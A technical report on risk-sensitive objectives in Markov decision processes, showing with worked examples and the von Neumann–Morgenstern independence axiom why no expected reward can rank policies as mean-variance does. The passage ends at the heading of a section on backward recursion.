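# Mean-variance and other risk-sensitive objectives that no expected reward can express

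## Returns, variance and the decision problem

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty and collects a numerical reward at each step. The standard aim is to maximize the expected total reward. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from the rewards it receives, mostly has the same aim. But the expected total does not show how much the actual total can vary. A plan that pays 100 for certain has the same expected total as one that pays 0 or 200 on a coin toss, yet few people who depend on the money would treat the two alike.

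Risk-sensitive objectives are meant to capture that difference. Under a mean-variance objective, the agent wants a high average total and a small spread around it. Harry Markowitz proposed this trade-off in 1952 for investors who choose a portfolio once. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, mention later uses in power systems, queues and inventories. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, add two cases where the agent acts repeatedly. In one, a fund manager rebalances during the year and cares about the mean and variance of the year's result. In the other, a manufacturer wants to deposit a lot of material on a surface while keeping the components nearly uniform.

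No reward function makes the expected total reward rank all ways of acting as a mean-variance objective ranks them, even if the state records the entire past. The standard methods therefore cannot, in general, optimize mean-variance through a change to the rewards, such as a penalty for each risky step. The same holds for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes. Explaining why requires specifying which variance is meant and what the agent may remember.

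### Processes, returns and policies

A finite-horizon Markov decision process has a fixed number of steps T, a finite set of states and a finite set of actions for each state. At every step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The agent then receives a random reward, and the process moves to a random next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of each reward and each next state depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the time.

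The *return*, W, is the sum of all the rewards in one run. It is a random quantity: the same agent acting in the same way will get different returns in different runs. Its average is the expected return, E[W], and its variance is

Var(W) = E[(W − E[W])²] = E[W²] − (E[W])².

When a process has no last step, one usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The return is then the sum of these discounted rewards.

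A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis sort policies by the information on which the action may depend:

- Under a *memoryless* policy, the action depends on the current state and the time.
- Under a policy *with accumulated reward*, it may also depend on the total reward collected so far in the run.
- Under a *history-dependent* policy, it may depend on every earlier state, action and reward.

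Each of these comes in a deterministic version, where the information determines the action, and a randomised version, where the agent may also choose at random, which makes six classes. For expected return the choice of class hardly matters, because a memoryless policy does as well as any other. When the objective includes variance, the best achievable result can differ between classes, and a two-step problem is enough to show this.

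### A two-step example

The following process comes from a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, with the actions renamed. At the start, the agent can stop or play. Stopping gives a reward of 0 and ends the run. Playing gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to the same second state either way. There the agent chooses a further reward of 0 or 1, which it receives with certainty, and the run ends.

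The agent has five deterministic plans. It can stop, play and then always take 0, or play and then always take 1. It can also let the second choice depend on the first reward, either to offset it (1 after 0, 0 after 1) or to match it (0 after 0, 1 after 1).

| Plan | Possible returns | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
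| Offset | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Amplify | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

"Always 1" has the highest mean return. "Offset" gives a return of exactly 1 in every run, though the agent turns down an available reward of 1 half of the time.

A memoryless agent cannot carry out "offset" or "amplify", because the second state looks the same after either first reward. Suppose the agent must keep the variance at zero. If it is memoryless and plays, its second reward is uncorrelated with its first, so the variances add up to at least 0.25. It therefore has to stop, and gets 0. An agent that knows its accumulated reward can use "offset" and get 1. This is how Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that memory can improve performance under a variance bound.

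### Penalised and constrained forms

The *penalised* form of the mean-variance objective puts the two quantities into one number,

E[W] − λ Var(W),

where λ ≥ 0 sets how much the agent dislikes spread. In the example, "always 1" scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and "offset" scores 1 for every λ. So "always 1" is the best of the five plans when λ is below 2, and "offset" is the best when λ is above 2. For a memoryless agent the choice is between "always 1" and "stop", and it stops once λ exceeds 6.

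In the *constrained* form, the agent seeks the largest E[W] among policies whose variance is at most some bound v, or the smallest variance among policies whose mean is at least some bound m. Mannor and Tsitsiklis study the yes-or-no question of whether there is a policy with mean at least m and variance at most v. A method that answers this question for all m and v can solve either constrained problem to any precision by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of candidate values. The Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides mean by standard deviation, is another way to trade the two off, and *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) lists it beside the penalised and constrained forms.

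Coin tosses have different effects in the two main forms. With a variance bound of 0.1 in the example, "stop" and "offset" are the only deterministic plans that meet the bound, so the best deterministic mean is 1. The agent can do better by following "offset" but taking a further 1 with probability 0.2 after a first reward of 1. The return is then 2 in a tenth of all runs and 1 in the rest, with mean 1.1 and variance 0.09. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that randomizing can help under a variance bound with an even smaller example, a single choice between a sure 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1. They also show that past events can replace the coin. An agent with no coin but full memory can base its choice on an irrelevant random event it saw earlier, and so beat a deterministic agent that knows only its state and accumulated reward.

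Under the penalised form this advantage disappears. Let q be the probability that the modified "offset" plan ends at 2. The score is 1 + q − λq(1 − q), which curves upwards in q, so it is highest at one end of the range, either plain "offset" or "always 1". Xia and Yu prove more generally that, for the penalised form, some deterministic policy that uses the accumulated reward is optimal among all policies, including randomised ones. Their proof uses a search over one extra number.

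### Variance of the return and variance per step

Many papers use "mean-variance" for a different quantity, which is how much single rewards vary from step to step rather than how much the total varies from run to run. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-penalized Markov decision processes*, penalise this variability in the stream of rewards. Kawai and Katoh (1987), in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, bound the steady-state variance of the reward in one transition, and find that a mixture of at most two deterministic policies is optimal. *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* defines two measures of variability for the long-run average case, which in general differ. Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, combines the long-run average of the rewards with their variance.

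Per-step variance is attractive because it depends only on *state-action frequencies*, the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. These frequencies determine how often each reward occurs, and therefore the mean and variance of the per-step reward. Per-step variance ignores the order of the rewards and any correlation between earlier and later ones, but the variance of the return depends on those correlations.

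In the two-step example, "offset", "amplify" and a memoryless agent that plays and then tosses a fair coin for its second reward all have the same state-action frequencies, because each takes each second action half of the time. At each step the reward is 1 with probability one half, so the per-step variance is 0.25 in all three cases, but the return variances are 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. Per-step variance can also rank two plans in the opposite order to return variance. Under "always 1", three quarters of all rewards are 1 and the per-step variance is about 0.19, lower than under "offset", although the return varies under "always 1" and not under "offset". An agent that penalised per-step variance would therefore never choose "offset" over "always 1", however risk-averse it was.

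There is at least a bound in one direction. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, define *reward volatility* as the variance of single rewards when each state counts by its discounted share of the time. They prove that

variance of the return ≤ reward volatility / (1 − γ)².

Low volatility therefore limits an agent's return variance, although with γ = 0.9 the limit is a hundred times the volatility. Over two undiscounted steps, the same argument gives a limit of four times the volatility, which "amplify" reaches exactly. Low return variance does not limit volatility in the same way. Bisi and colleagues give the example of a stock price that moves a great deal during the day and closes where it opened.

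Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to control. Bisi and colleagues see it as the reason to prefer volatility, since a bank that checks its positions every day cares about swings along the way. In their deterministic example, two policies have the same return and no return variance, but one has a hundred times the volatility of the other. If the more volatile policy earned slightly more, a mean-variance agent would choose it for any λ. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) uses much the same fact as an objection. In a deterministic process the total return carries no risk, yet the per-step variance is positive unless all the rewards are equal. Adding a constant to one reward, such as the reward for reaching a goal, leaves the variance of the return unchanged but may change the per-step variance a lot.

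The two sides are solving different problems, and each is right about its own. The fund manager who answers for the year's result needs the variance of the return, which is the quantity in the mean-variance objective defined above. *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2013) likewise describes the formulation of Filar, Kallenberg and Lee as a qualitatively different problem.

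### Why averaging a reward is no longer harmless

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people often replace a random reward with its average for the given state and action. This is harmless there because the expected return stays the same under every memoryless policy. But Ma and Yu (2018) point out in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the replacement preserves only the mean of the rewards.

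Their example is a shop with room for two items. Each sale brings in 8, an order costs 4 plus 2 per item, and demand is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A shop with empty shelves that orders two items pays 8. Its reward for that step is −8, 0 or 8, depending on demand, and averages 0. Replacing the random reward with this average in the model leaves the expected return unchanged but reduces the variance of that step's reward from 32 to 0.

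In the two-step example, replacing the first reward with a certain 0.5 can change which policy is optimal. "Always 0" then returns exactly 0.5 and "always 1" exactly 1.5, both with zero variance, and "offset" has no randomness to cancel. "Always 1" is therefore optimal in the simplified model for every λ, but in the real process it is no longer optimal once λ exceeds 2.

Ma and Yu fix this by adding the last transition and its reward to the state. Each reward is then a fixed function of the state, and the distribution of the return is unchanged.

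### Sobel's recursion for the variance

For one fixed policy, the variance of the return is easy to calculate. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived the formula for the discounted case. Write p(j|s) for the probability that the process moves from state s to state j under the policy, and r(s,j) for the reward on that move. The expected return v(s) from each state satisfies the familiar equation

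v(s) = Σⱼ p(j|s) [r(s,j) + γ v(j)].

The variance V(s) of the return from state s satisfies a similar one:

V(s) = θ(s) + γ² Σⱼ p(j|s) V(j), where

θ(s) = Σⱼ p(j|s) [r(s,j) + γ v(j)]² − v(s)².

The formula applies the law of total variance to the next state, which splits the variance into two parts. The first, θ(s), is the variance that comes from not knowing the next state, with each possible state counted at its average value. The second is the variance that remains once the next state is known, averaged over the possible next states. It is multiplied by γ² because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². To compute V, one solves a linear system for v, computes θ from v, and solves a second linear system for V. For a finite horizon, one computes the same quantities backwards from the last step.

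One of Sobel's examples shows the calculation. Let γ be 0.5. State 1 gives a reward of 10 per step forever, so its value is 20. State 2 gives 1.5 per step forever, so its value is 3. From state 3, the agent can collect 1.5 and move to state 2, for a certain return of 3. Or it can wait without reward, and at each step move to state 1 with probability 0.2 or stay in state 3 with probability 0.8. Waiting has an expected return of 10/3, slightly more than 3. Its variance is about 13.89, found by computing θ(3) = 11.11 and solving V(3) = 11.11 + 0.25 × 0.8 × V(3). In the penalised form, the certain return therefore scores higher than waiting when λ is above 0.024.

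Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, shows that V is the expected discounted return of the same process with discount factor γ² and with θ as the reward. Standard methods for maximising expected return still do not directly apply to minimising variance, or to maximising a mixture of v and V, because they need a reward function that stays fixed while the agent compares policies. θ(s) contains v, which depends on what the agent will do in every state it may reach later, so changing the action in one state also changes θ in other states.

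Sobel gives a counterexample showing that variance lacks a property of expected return that standard algorithms rely on to improve a policy piece by piece. With expected return, if one way of continuing is at least as good as another from every state, it remains at least as good when the agent takes the same first step before either. Take two states and γ = 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so the return from it is 2. State 1 gives no reward. Under the continuation "go", the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 at once, and the return from state 1 is 1. Under "stay", it remains in state 1 forever, and the return from state 1 is 0. Neither continuation involves chance, so the variance is zero from both states under both.

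Now suppose the agent starts in state 1 and its first step leads to either state with equal probability. If "go" follows, the return is 1 or 0.5 and the variance is 1/16. If "stay" follows, the return is 1 or 0 and the variance is 1/4. The two continuations have equal variances from every state, but adding the first step makes their variances unequal, because the difference between the two states' average returns now adds to the variance. Sobel concluded that one could still run the usual improvement steps on a criterion such as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but that one should doubt whether the procedure stops and whether the policy it stops at is the best.

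Xia found a special case without this difficulty. Suppose we fix the expected return from every state in advance and allow only policies that achieve exactly those values. Then v is the same for all allowed policies, θ becomes a genuine reward that depends on the state and the action, and policy improvement finds the policy with the least variance. But the mean-variance problem concerns only the mean from the start, not from every state, and for given values there may be only one allowed policy or none. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had already proved that an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist for the general problem with a variance bound.

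## Why no expected reward gives the same ranking as mean-variance

Sobel's θ(s) changes whenever the policy changes, so it cannot serve as a fixed reward. A reward *expresses* an objective if its expected sum ranks all policies exactly as the objective does, including ties. In general, no reward expresses the mean-variance objective, even if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far in the run. The proof takes two policies that the objective ranks equally and chooses between them by coin toss.

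### Every reward is a score for whole runs

A *trajectory* is the complete record of one run, with every state, action and reward in order. Suppose the state contains this record up to the present moment, and a designer attaches new rewards to these enlarged states in any way at all. When the run ends, the new rewards add up to a single number, f(trajectory). Discounting alters the number, but the trajectory still determines it. If the new rewards are themselves random, the designer can replace each one by its average given the history, since only their expected sum matters now. The value of a policy is therefore

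E[f(trajectory)] = Σ P(trajectory) f(trajectory),

where P(trajectory) is the probability of that trajectory under the policy.

Conversely, every function f comes from some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a utility u(h) for each history h and define the reward for a further transition t as the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h with t added at the end. When these rewards are summed over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the run minus a constant. A designer can therefore reward the squared return, the lowest point of the run or anything else that one trajectory determines. Variance does not seem to be such a quantity, because (W − E[W])² contains an average over all possible runs. This does not prove that no reward works, since a quite different f might still produce the same ranking as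 mean-variance.

An agent following a *mixture* of two policies picks one at the start, policy 1 with probability p or policy 2 with probability 1 − p, and sticks to it. Each trajectory then has probability pP₁ + (1 − p)P₂, so the expected value of f under the mixture is the same weighted average of its expected values under the two policies. If two policies have equal expected reward, every mixture of them has that expected reward too.

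### A coin toss adds variance

Let the two policies have mean returns m₁ and m₂ and variances V₁ and V₂. The mean of the mixture is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₂. The squared return also averages in this way, since one trajectory determines it. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out, E[W] and E[W²] are both linear in the probabilities, and the variance is not. Because E[W²] equals variance plus squared mean, the variance of the mixture is

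p(V₁ + m₁²) + (1 − p)(V₂ + m₂²) − (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₂)²
= pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term is the variance that comes from not knowing how the coin will land. It is zero only if the means are equal or there is no real toss. Write S for the mean-variance score E[W] − λ Var(W). Then

S(mixture) = pS₁ + (1 − p)S₂ − λp(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)².

If two policies have equal mean-variance scores but different means, any mixture that gives both policies positive probability scores strictly less than either. But an expected reward that ranks the two policies equally must also rank the mixture equal to them, so it cannot give the same ranking as mean-variance.

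A single choice between a safe option and a gamble is enough to show it, with λ = 1:

| Policy | Return | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0 with probability 0.75, 2 with probability 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Suppose a designer looks for a reward that gives this ranking, assigning a total of a to the safe option, b to a lost gamble and c to a won gamble. The values a and b may differ, even though the return is 0 in both cases. The safe option and the gamble tie, so a = (b + c)/2. The mixture is then worth a/2 + b/4 + c/4, which also equals a, but the ranking places it below both.

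The same construction works for every λ above zero if the prize is 2/λ instead of 2. But for some processes and some values of λ, an expected reward does give the same ranking. If the prize stays at 2 and the agent gambles with probability q, its score is (1 − 2λ)q + λq². When λ is at most 0.5, this score rises with q, so the ordinary expected return ranks the policies in the same order. When λ is above 0.5, the score first falls and then rises, which no expected reward can match because it has to be linear in q. In processes where all policies have the same mean, the extra term vanishes, and a reward of −W² at the end of the run ranks the policies by their variance.

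A variance bound also cannot be replaced by a bound on an expected cost. If two policies keep an expected cost below some limit, every mixture of them does too, but this is not true of variance. Suppose one policy's return is always 0 and another's is always 1. Both have zero variance, but an even mixture of them has variance 0.25, so a variance bound of 0.1 allows both policies and excludes the mixture.

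### Whether the agent has a coin

Whether an agent can carry out the mixture depends on what it can observe and remember. In the most general class of policies that Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider, an action may depend on all earlier random draws, so the agent can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. An agent that must randomize independently at each step can also match the mixture if it remembers the whole history. It picks each action with the action's probability under the mixture given that history, which makes every trajectory exactly as likely as with an initial toss. An agent that sees only the current state and the time cannot in general do this over several steps, but it can in the example above, which has only one decision.

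The same difficulty arises without a coin, because chance events in the process can replace it. Suppose the process first moves to a red or a blue state with equal probability and no reward, and the agent then chooses between the safe option and the gamble. With λ = 1, two of the four deterministic policies, "always safe" and "always gamble", score 0, and the two that gamble in only one state score −0.25. Under any reward function, a policy's value is the average of its expected rewards after red and after blue, so the values of the first two policies must have the same sum as the values of the other two. But the mean-variance ranking puts each of the first two above each of the others, which would make the first sum larger, so no expected reward can give this ranking.

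All of this applies to states that record what has happened in the run. States that hold the whole probability distribution of the return are different, and they matter for explaining why the agent abandons its own plan.

### A nonlinear formula is not enough

It is tempting to shorten the argument to "variance is nonlinear in the probabilities and expected reward is linear". That would prove too much. Entropic risk, another common risk-averse objective, is

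−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βW)], with β > 0.

With β = 1, the safe option in the table has an entropic value of 0 and the gamble has a value of about 0.566. Their even mixture has a value of about 0.244, which is below the average of the two values, 0.283, so this objective is nonlinear too.

An expected reward can still express the ranking given by entropic risk. The logarithm preserves order, so a policy has a higher entropic value exactly when it has a higher expected utility E[−e^(−βW)]. If the state includes the accumulated reward, the designer can give a new reward of e^(−βw) − e^(−βw′) whenever the accumulated reward moves from w to w′. These new rewards add up to 1 − e^(−βW) over the run, and their expected sum ranks all policies as entropic risk does.

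An expected reward can express any objective of the form g(E[f(trajectory)]) with g strictly increasing, because E[f(trajectory)] gives the same ranking. Whether a reward can express an objective therefore depends on the ranking the objective gives, not on how its formula is written.

### The independence axiom

Decision theory has had the right condition on rankings since the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms for choice between lotteries. A lottery here is a probability distribution over trajectories. For lotteries A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the *independence axiom* is:

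A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with a person who prefers an apple to a banana and can toss either of two coins with the same chance of heads. Heads brings the apple with one coin and the banana with the other, and tails brings chocolate with both. Under independence, this person prefers the coin that can bring the apple, however small the chance of heads, because tails brings chocolate either way.

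The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem involves three further axioms. Completeness requires the ranking to compare every pair of lotteries, and transitivity requires it to contain no cycles. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on trajectories. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem in this form as background to its study of lexicographic objectives, which give one goal absolute priority over another and violate continuity.

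The mean-variance ranking is complete and transitive because it comes from a numerical score. The score of a mixture also changes smoothly with the mixing probability p, so if one distribution ranks between two others, some mixture of those two ranks equal to it. An expected reward can express a ranking with these properties exactly when the ranking satisfies independence.

Mixing two options evenly with the same third option can reverse their mean-variance ranking, which cannot happen under expected reward. With λ = 1, a certain return of 0.1 scores 0.1 and beats an even gamble on 0 or 2, which scores 0. Suppose each is mixed evenly with a certain return of 2. The mixture with 0.1 has mean 1.05 and variance about 0.90, so it scores about 0.15. The mixture with the gamble has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so it scores 0.75 and is now preferred. The order changes because 0.1 is far from the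 mean once a return of 2 is likely, and the agent counts that deviation as risk. A score f(trajectory) cannot express this, because it depends only on the trajectory that occurred and not on what else might have happened.

### The equal-mixture test and the median

The coin-toss proof used only a special case of independence, which Johnstone and Lindley (2013) call *Buridan's axiom* in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*. Under this axiom, a decision-maker who is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two. No expected reward can express a ranking that violates the axiom. Mean-variance and CVaR both violate it.

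An objective can pass the equal-mixture test even when no expected reward gives the same ranking. One example is the median, meaning the smallest value that the return stays at or below in at least half of all runs. It passes because any mixture of two policies with the same median also has that median. But it violates independence. A policy that always returns 1 has a higher median than a policy that always returns 0, yet if each is given 40% weight in a mixture with a policy that always returns 5, both mixtures have median 5. Independence doesn't allow a strict preference to become a tie in this way. With an expected reward, the mixture containing the first policy would still score higher, by 40% of the original difference.

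The median also violates continuity, since no mixture of a certain 0 and a certain 5 has median 1. But an objective can vary smoothly and pass the equal-mixture test even though no expected reward gives the same ranking. Expected earnings divided by expected time is an example. If two policies have the same ratio, their mixtures have it too. Yet a policy that earns 1 in one hour has a better ratio than one that earns 3 in four hours, and the order reverses when each is mixed evenly with a policy that earns nothing in ten hours. The ratios are then 0.5/5.5, about 0.09, and 1.5/7, about 0.21.

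### Quadratic utility and Borch's objection

Is there any expected utility that depends on the mean and variance alone? Johnstone and Lindley review an old dispute in finance about this. If a ranking of all possible returns is to depend only on mean and variance and also satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the utility must be quadratic. For the utility W − λW²,

E[W − λW²] = E[W] − λ Var(W) − λ(E[W])².

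Expected quadratic utility is the mean-variance score with an extra penalty on the squared mean. A reward can express it if the state includes the accumulated reward, but the extra term changes the ranking. With λ = 1, the safe option in the table has an expected quadratic utility of 0, the gamble −1 and the mixture −0.5. The mixture's value is the average of the other two, as an expected reward requires, but the safe option and the gamble no longer tie.

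Johnstone and Lindley also show the difference geometrically, by plotting each lottery by its standard deviation σ and mean μ. The mixtures of a certain return and a risky one lie on an arc of a circle, so an agent who obeys Buridan's axiom must have circular indifference curves. But lotteries with the same penalised score c lie on the parabola μ = c + λσ². In the example, the even mixture has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. An agent with λ = 1 would regard it as equal to the other two lotteries only if its mean were 0.75.

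The dispute began in 1969 with a different complaint, when the insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that nobody could sensibly be indifferent between lotteries based on their means and variances. He later warned students that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". In an example by Johnstone and Lindley, one ticket pays 25 or −5 and another pays 45 or −5, with equal probability in each case. The first has mean 10 and variance 225, and the second has mean 20 and variance 625. A mean-variance agent with λ = 0.025 gives both a score of 4.375, although the second ticket pays 20 more if it wins and the same if it loses.

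Borch's objection is serious, but it does not settle whether a reward can express the objective, because a ranking that a reward can express may also treat a clearly better ticket as no better. David Baron replied in 1977 that the fault lies in quadratic utility, which falls once the payoff passes a certain point. An agent with the utility 70x − x², which peaks at x = 35, is also indifferent between these tickets, because 25 and 45 are equally far from the peak. That agent still maximises expected utility and satisfies independence.

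There is one class of returns for which the penalised form does agree with an expected utility. If W has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

E[e^(−κW)] = e^(−κμ + κ²σ²/2).

The expected exponential utility −e^(−κW) therefore ranks normal returns by μ − κσ²/2, which is the mean-variance score with λ = κ/2. Johnstone and Lindley object that a mixture of normal distributions is usually not normal, so a decision-maker can get a non-normal return by tossing a coin to choose between two normal ones. This report's basic model has finitely many steps and finitely many possible rewards, so returns that vary are never exactly normal and the agreement is at best approximate.

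### An obstacle that memory removes

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a result that is easy to confuse with the mixture argument. They start with an agent choosing between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 11 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but many people would rather have the 5. Economists describe such people with a concave utility function u, which rises less and less steeply. A natural idea is to build u into the reward, so that the new return equals u(old return).

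Their Theorem 2 rules this out for *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state and action. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted returns of two Markov rewards, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If G₁ and G₂ rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order, then they differ only by an *affine* change, a rescaling and a shift, so G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constant a and positive b. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic utility of another non-trivial Markov return.

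The proof reduces each sequence to the discounted number of times it contains each state-action pair. A Markov return is a linear function of these counts. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, sequences built from just two distinct pairs can produce every possible split of the total count between them, much as binary digits can produce every number between 0 and 1. The counts therefore fill whole line segments, and two linear functions with the same level sets on these segments must be affine transformations of each other.

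Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the lower limit of 0.5 on the discount factor, but it does need some lower limit. With one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.01, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 order all sequences by the first step at which they differ. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 give the same order, but no affine transformation turns one set of rewards into the other.

This obstacle comes from limits on what the reward can depend on, and it disappears when the state carries more information. If the state includes the accumulated reward w, a designer can set the reward at each step to u(w′) − u(w), where w′ is the total after the step, and these rewards add up to the utility of the return. Skalse and Abate note a related exception for tree-shaped processes, where only one path leads to each state and the new return can be any transformation of the old one. Each state in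 a tree already identifies its whole past, which is what adding information to the state achieves in other processes. They set this case aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another environment.

Bowling and colleagues draw the same distinction in their axioms. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give a reward that may depend on the whole history, and a Markov reward requires a further axiom. Without discounting, this axiom requires the agent to be indifferent about which of two equally likely histories has an extra transition added to its front. Suppose the histories have returns of 0 and 2, and the extra transition is worth 1. Adding it to the poorer history gives returns of 1 or 2, while adding it to the richer one gives 0 or 3. An agent with a concave utility prefers the 1 or 2, so it violates the extra axiom even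 though it satisfies independence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise find that the ordinary sum of rewards needs stronger conditions than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

A mean-variance agent violates independence itself, so a longer memory does not help. Another theorem by Skalse and Abate, on agents with several goals, is more relevant here. If a single Markov reward on the same states expresses an objective that depends on the expected returns of several rewards, then a fixed weighted sum of those rewards also expresses it. Once the state includes the accumulated reward, E[W] and E[W²] are two such expected returns. The mean-variance score is E[W] − λE[W²] + λ(E[W])², and no fixed weighting reproduces its ranking in general because the last term squares E[W].

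### Scores for trajectories and scores for distributions

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, from Markov rewards to temporal logic, and determines for all 289 ordered pairs whether the first formalism can express the second. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

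The 17 formalisms include *functions from trajectories to reals*, which rank policies by E[f(trajectory)] and can express exactly the same objectives as a reward on a history-based state. The more expressive *functions from trajectory lotteries to reals* assign a number to the whole probability distribution over trajectories. They can express the mean-variance objective, CVaR and the median.

Subramani and colleagues prove that scores for distributions can express everything that scores for trajectories can, and more. Their example is an objective that is met when a given trajectory occurs with probability at least 0.5, with no benefit from higher probabilities. Scores for trajectories cannot express this, because if the expected score rises as the trajectory becomes more likely, it keeps rising past 0.5. The objective also violates the independence axiom, which requires two tied policies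 to stay tied when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Policies that produce the trajectory with probability 0 and 0.4 tie because both miss the threshold. Mixing each evenly with a policy that produces it with probability 0.8 gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and only the second meets the threshold.

Subramani and colleagues also prove that functions from trajectories to reals are no more expressive than a Markov reward with a nonlinear function applied to its return. This is consistent with the limits on Markov rewards because the nonlinear function is outside the reward. A designer can choose rewards so that every trajectory has a different return, and the outer function can then recover the trajectory from its return. They concede that this needs unlimited numerical precision.

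The comparison with the previous section needs a qualification, because Subramani and colleagues consider only *stationary* policies, whose choices depend on the current state alone. They show that the discounted frequencies of transitions determine such a policy's entire distribution over trajectories, so a function of those frequencies could capture even the variance of the return. In the two-step example, "offset" and "amplify" have the same frequencies but return variances of 0 and 1. This does not contradict their result, because both plans depend on the accumulated reward and so are not stationary. Subramani and colleagues note that this part of their map changes when policies may use history. Their negative results still hold, because a formalism that cannot produce some ranking of the stationary policies cannot produce a larger ranking that contains it.

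They also question whether the extra expressive power is worth having. If sensible preferences should satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from going beyond functions of trajectories. This is a strong argument against mean-variance for someone who cares only about the one run that takes place. It is weaker for a manufacturer who makes many components and wants them alike, because the spread between runs is then a visible property of the batch.

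### Same ranking or same optimal policy

The impossibility matters less in practice to a designer who only needs the best policy under the reward to also be the best under mean-variance. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can make any one deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the state, by giving 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. Xia and Yu proved that the penalised mean-variance form always has a deterministic optimal policy that uses the accumulated reward, so the construction applies to every such problem if the state includes the accumulated reward.

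But the designer must already know the optimal policy, and the reward may rank the other policies badly. In the two-step example with λ = 3, "offset" is optimal. Under mean-variance, "always 1" scores 0.75 and "always 0" scores −0.25, but each departs from "offset" in half of all runs, so the reward gives both −0.5. "Stop" scores 0 and "amplify" scores −2, but the reward gives both −1.

Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, define expression by the ranking of policies, mainly because a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment. The algorithm moves between imperfect policies, so the reward has to favour the better ones. This definition is demanding, since a reward fails if it misorders even one pair of poor policies. A designer who can solve the problem exactly needs only a reward that shares an optimal policy with the objective, and can find one by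 searching over a target, without knowing the policy in advance.

With λ = 1, the safe option and the gamble in the table are both optimal under the mean-variance objective, but their mixture is not. Under an expected reward, a mixture of two optimal policies is always optimal. A designer can choose a reward that makes either policy the only optimal one, but no reward has exactly these two as its optimal policies.

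### Learning a reward from people

Both papers draw conclusions for *reward learning*, in which a program infers a reward from human behaviour or judgements. Subramani and colleagues cite a simulated robot that learned to do backflips. People find it hard to write down a reward for a backflip but easy to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Most reward-learning methods fit a model that assigns a number to each transition, and so assume that a Markov reward can describe what people want. Skalse and Abate conclude that this assumption will often be wrong, and that in some cases even a carefully designed reward cannot reliably produce the desired behaviour. Both papers call for methods that can learn other kinds of objective. Skalse and Abate leave for later work the question of how much an agent loses by following the best Markov approximation.

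A model that scores whole trajectories can represent risk-averse preferences given by a concave utility of the return, but it cannot represent mean-variance preferences, however much data it is trained on. Also, λ cannot be learned from the usual data, which are comparisons between two finished runs. A known result has no variance, so someone who compares the runs by their mean-variance scores will pick the one with the higher return, whatever their λ. Learning λ would require people to compare gambles, or policies whose results vary from run to run.

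## What tracking the accumulated reward recovers

Adding the accumulated reward to the state turns E[u(W)] into an expected reward for every function u, but it does not do this for mean-variance. An agent that knows how much it has collected can optimize any expected utility by ordinary dynamic programming, working backward from the last step.

### The backward recursion

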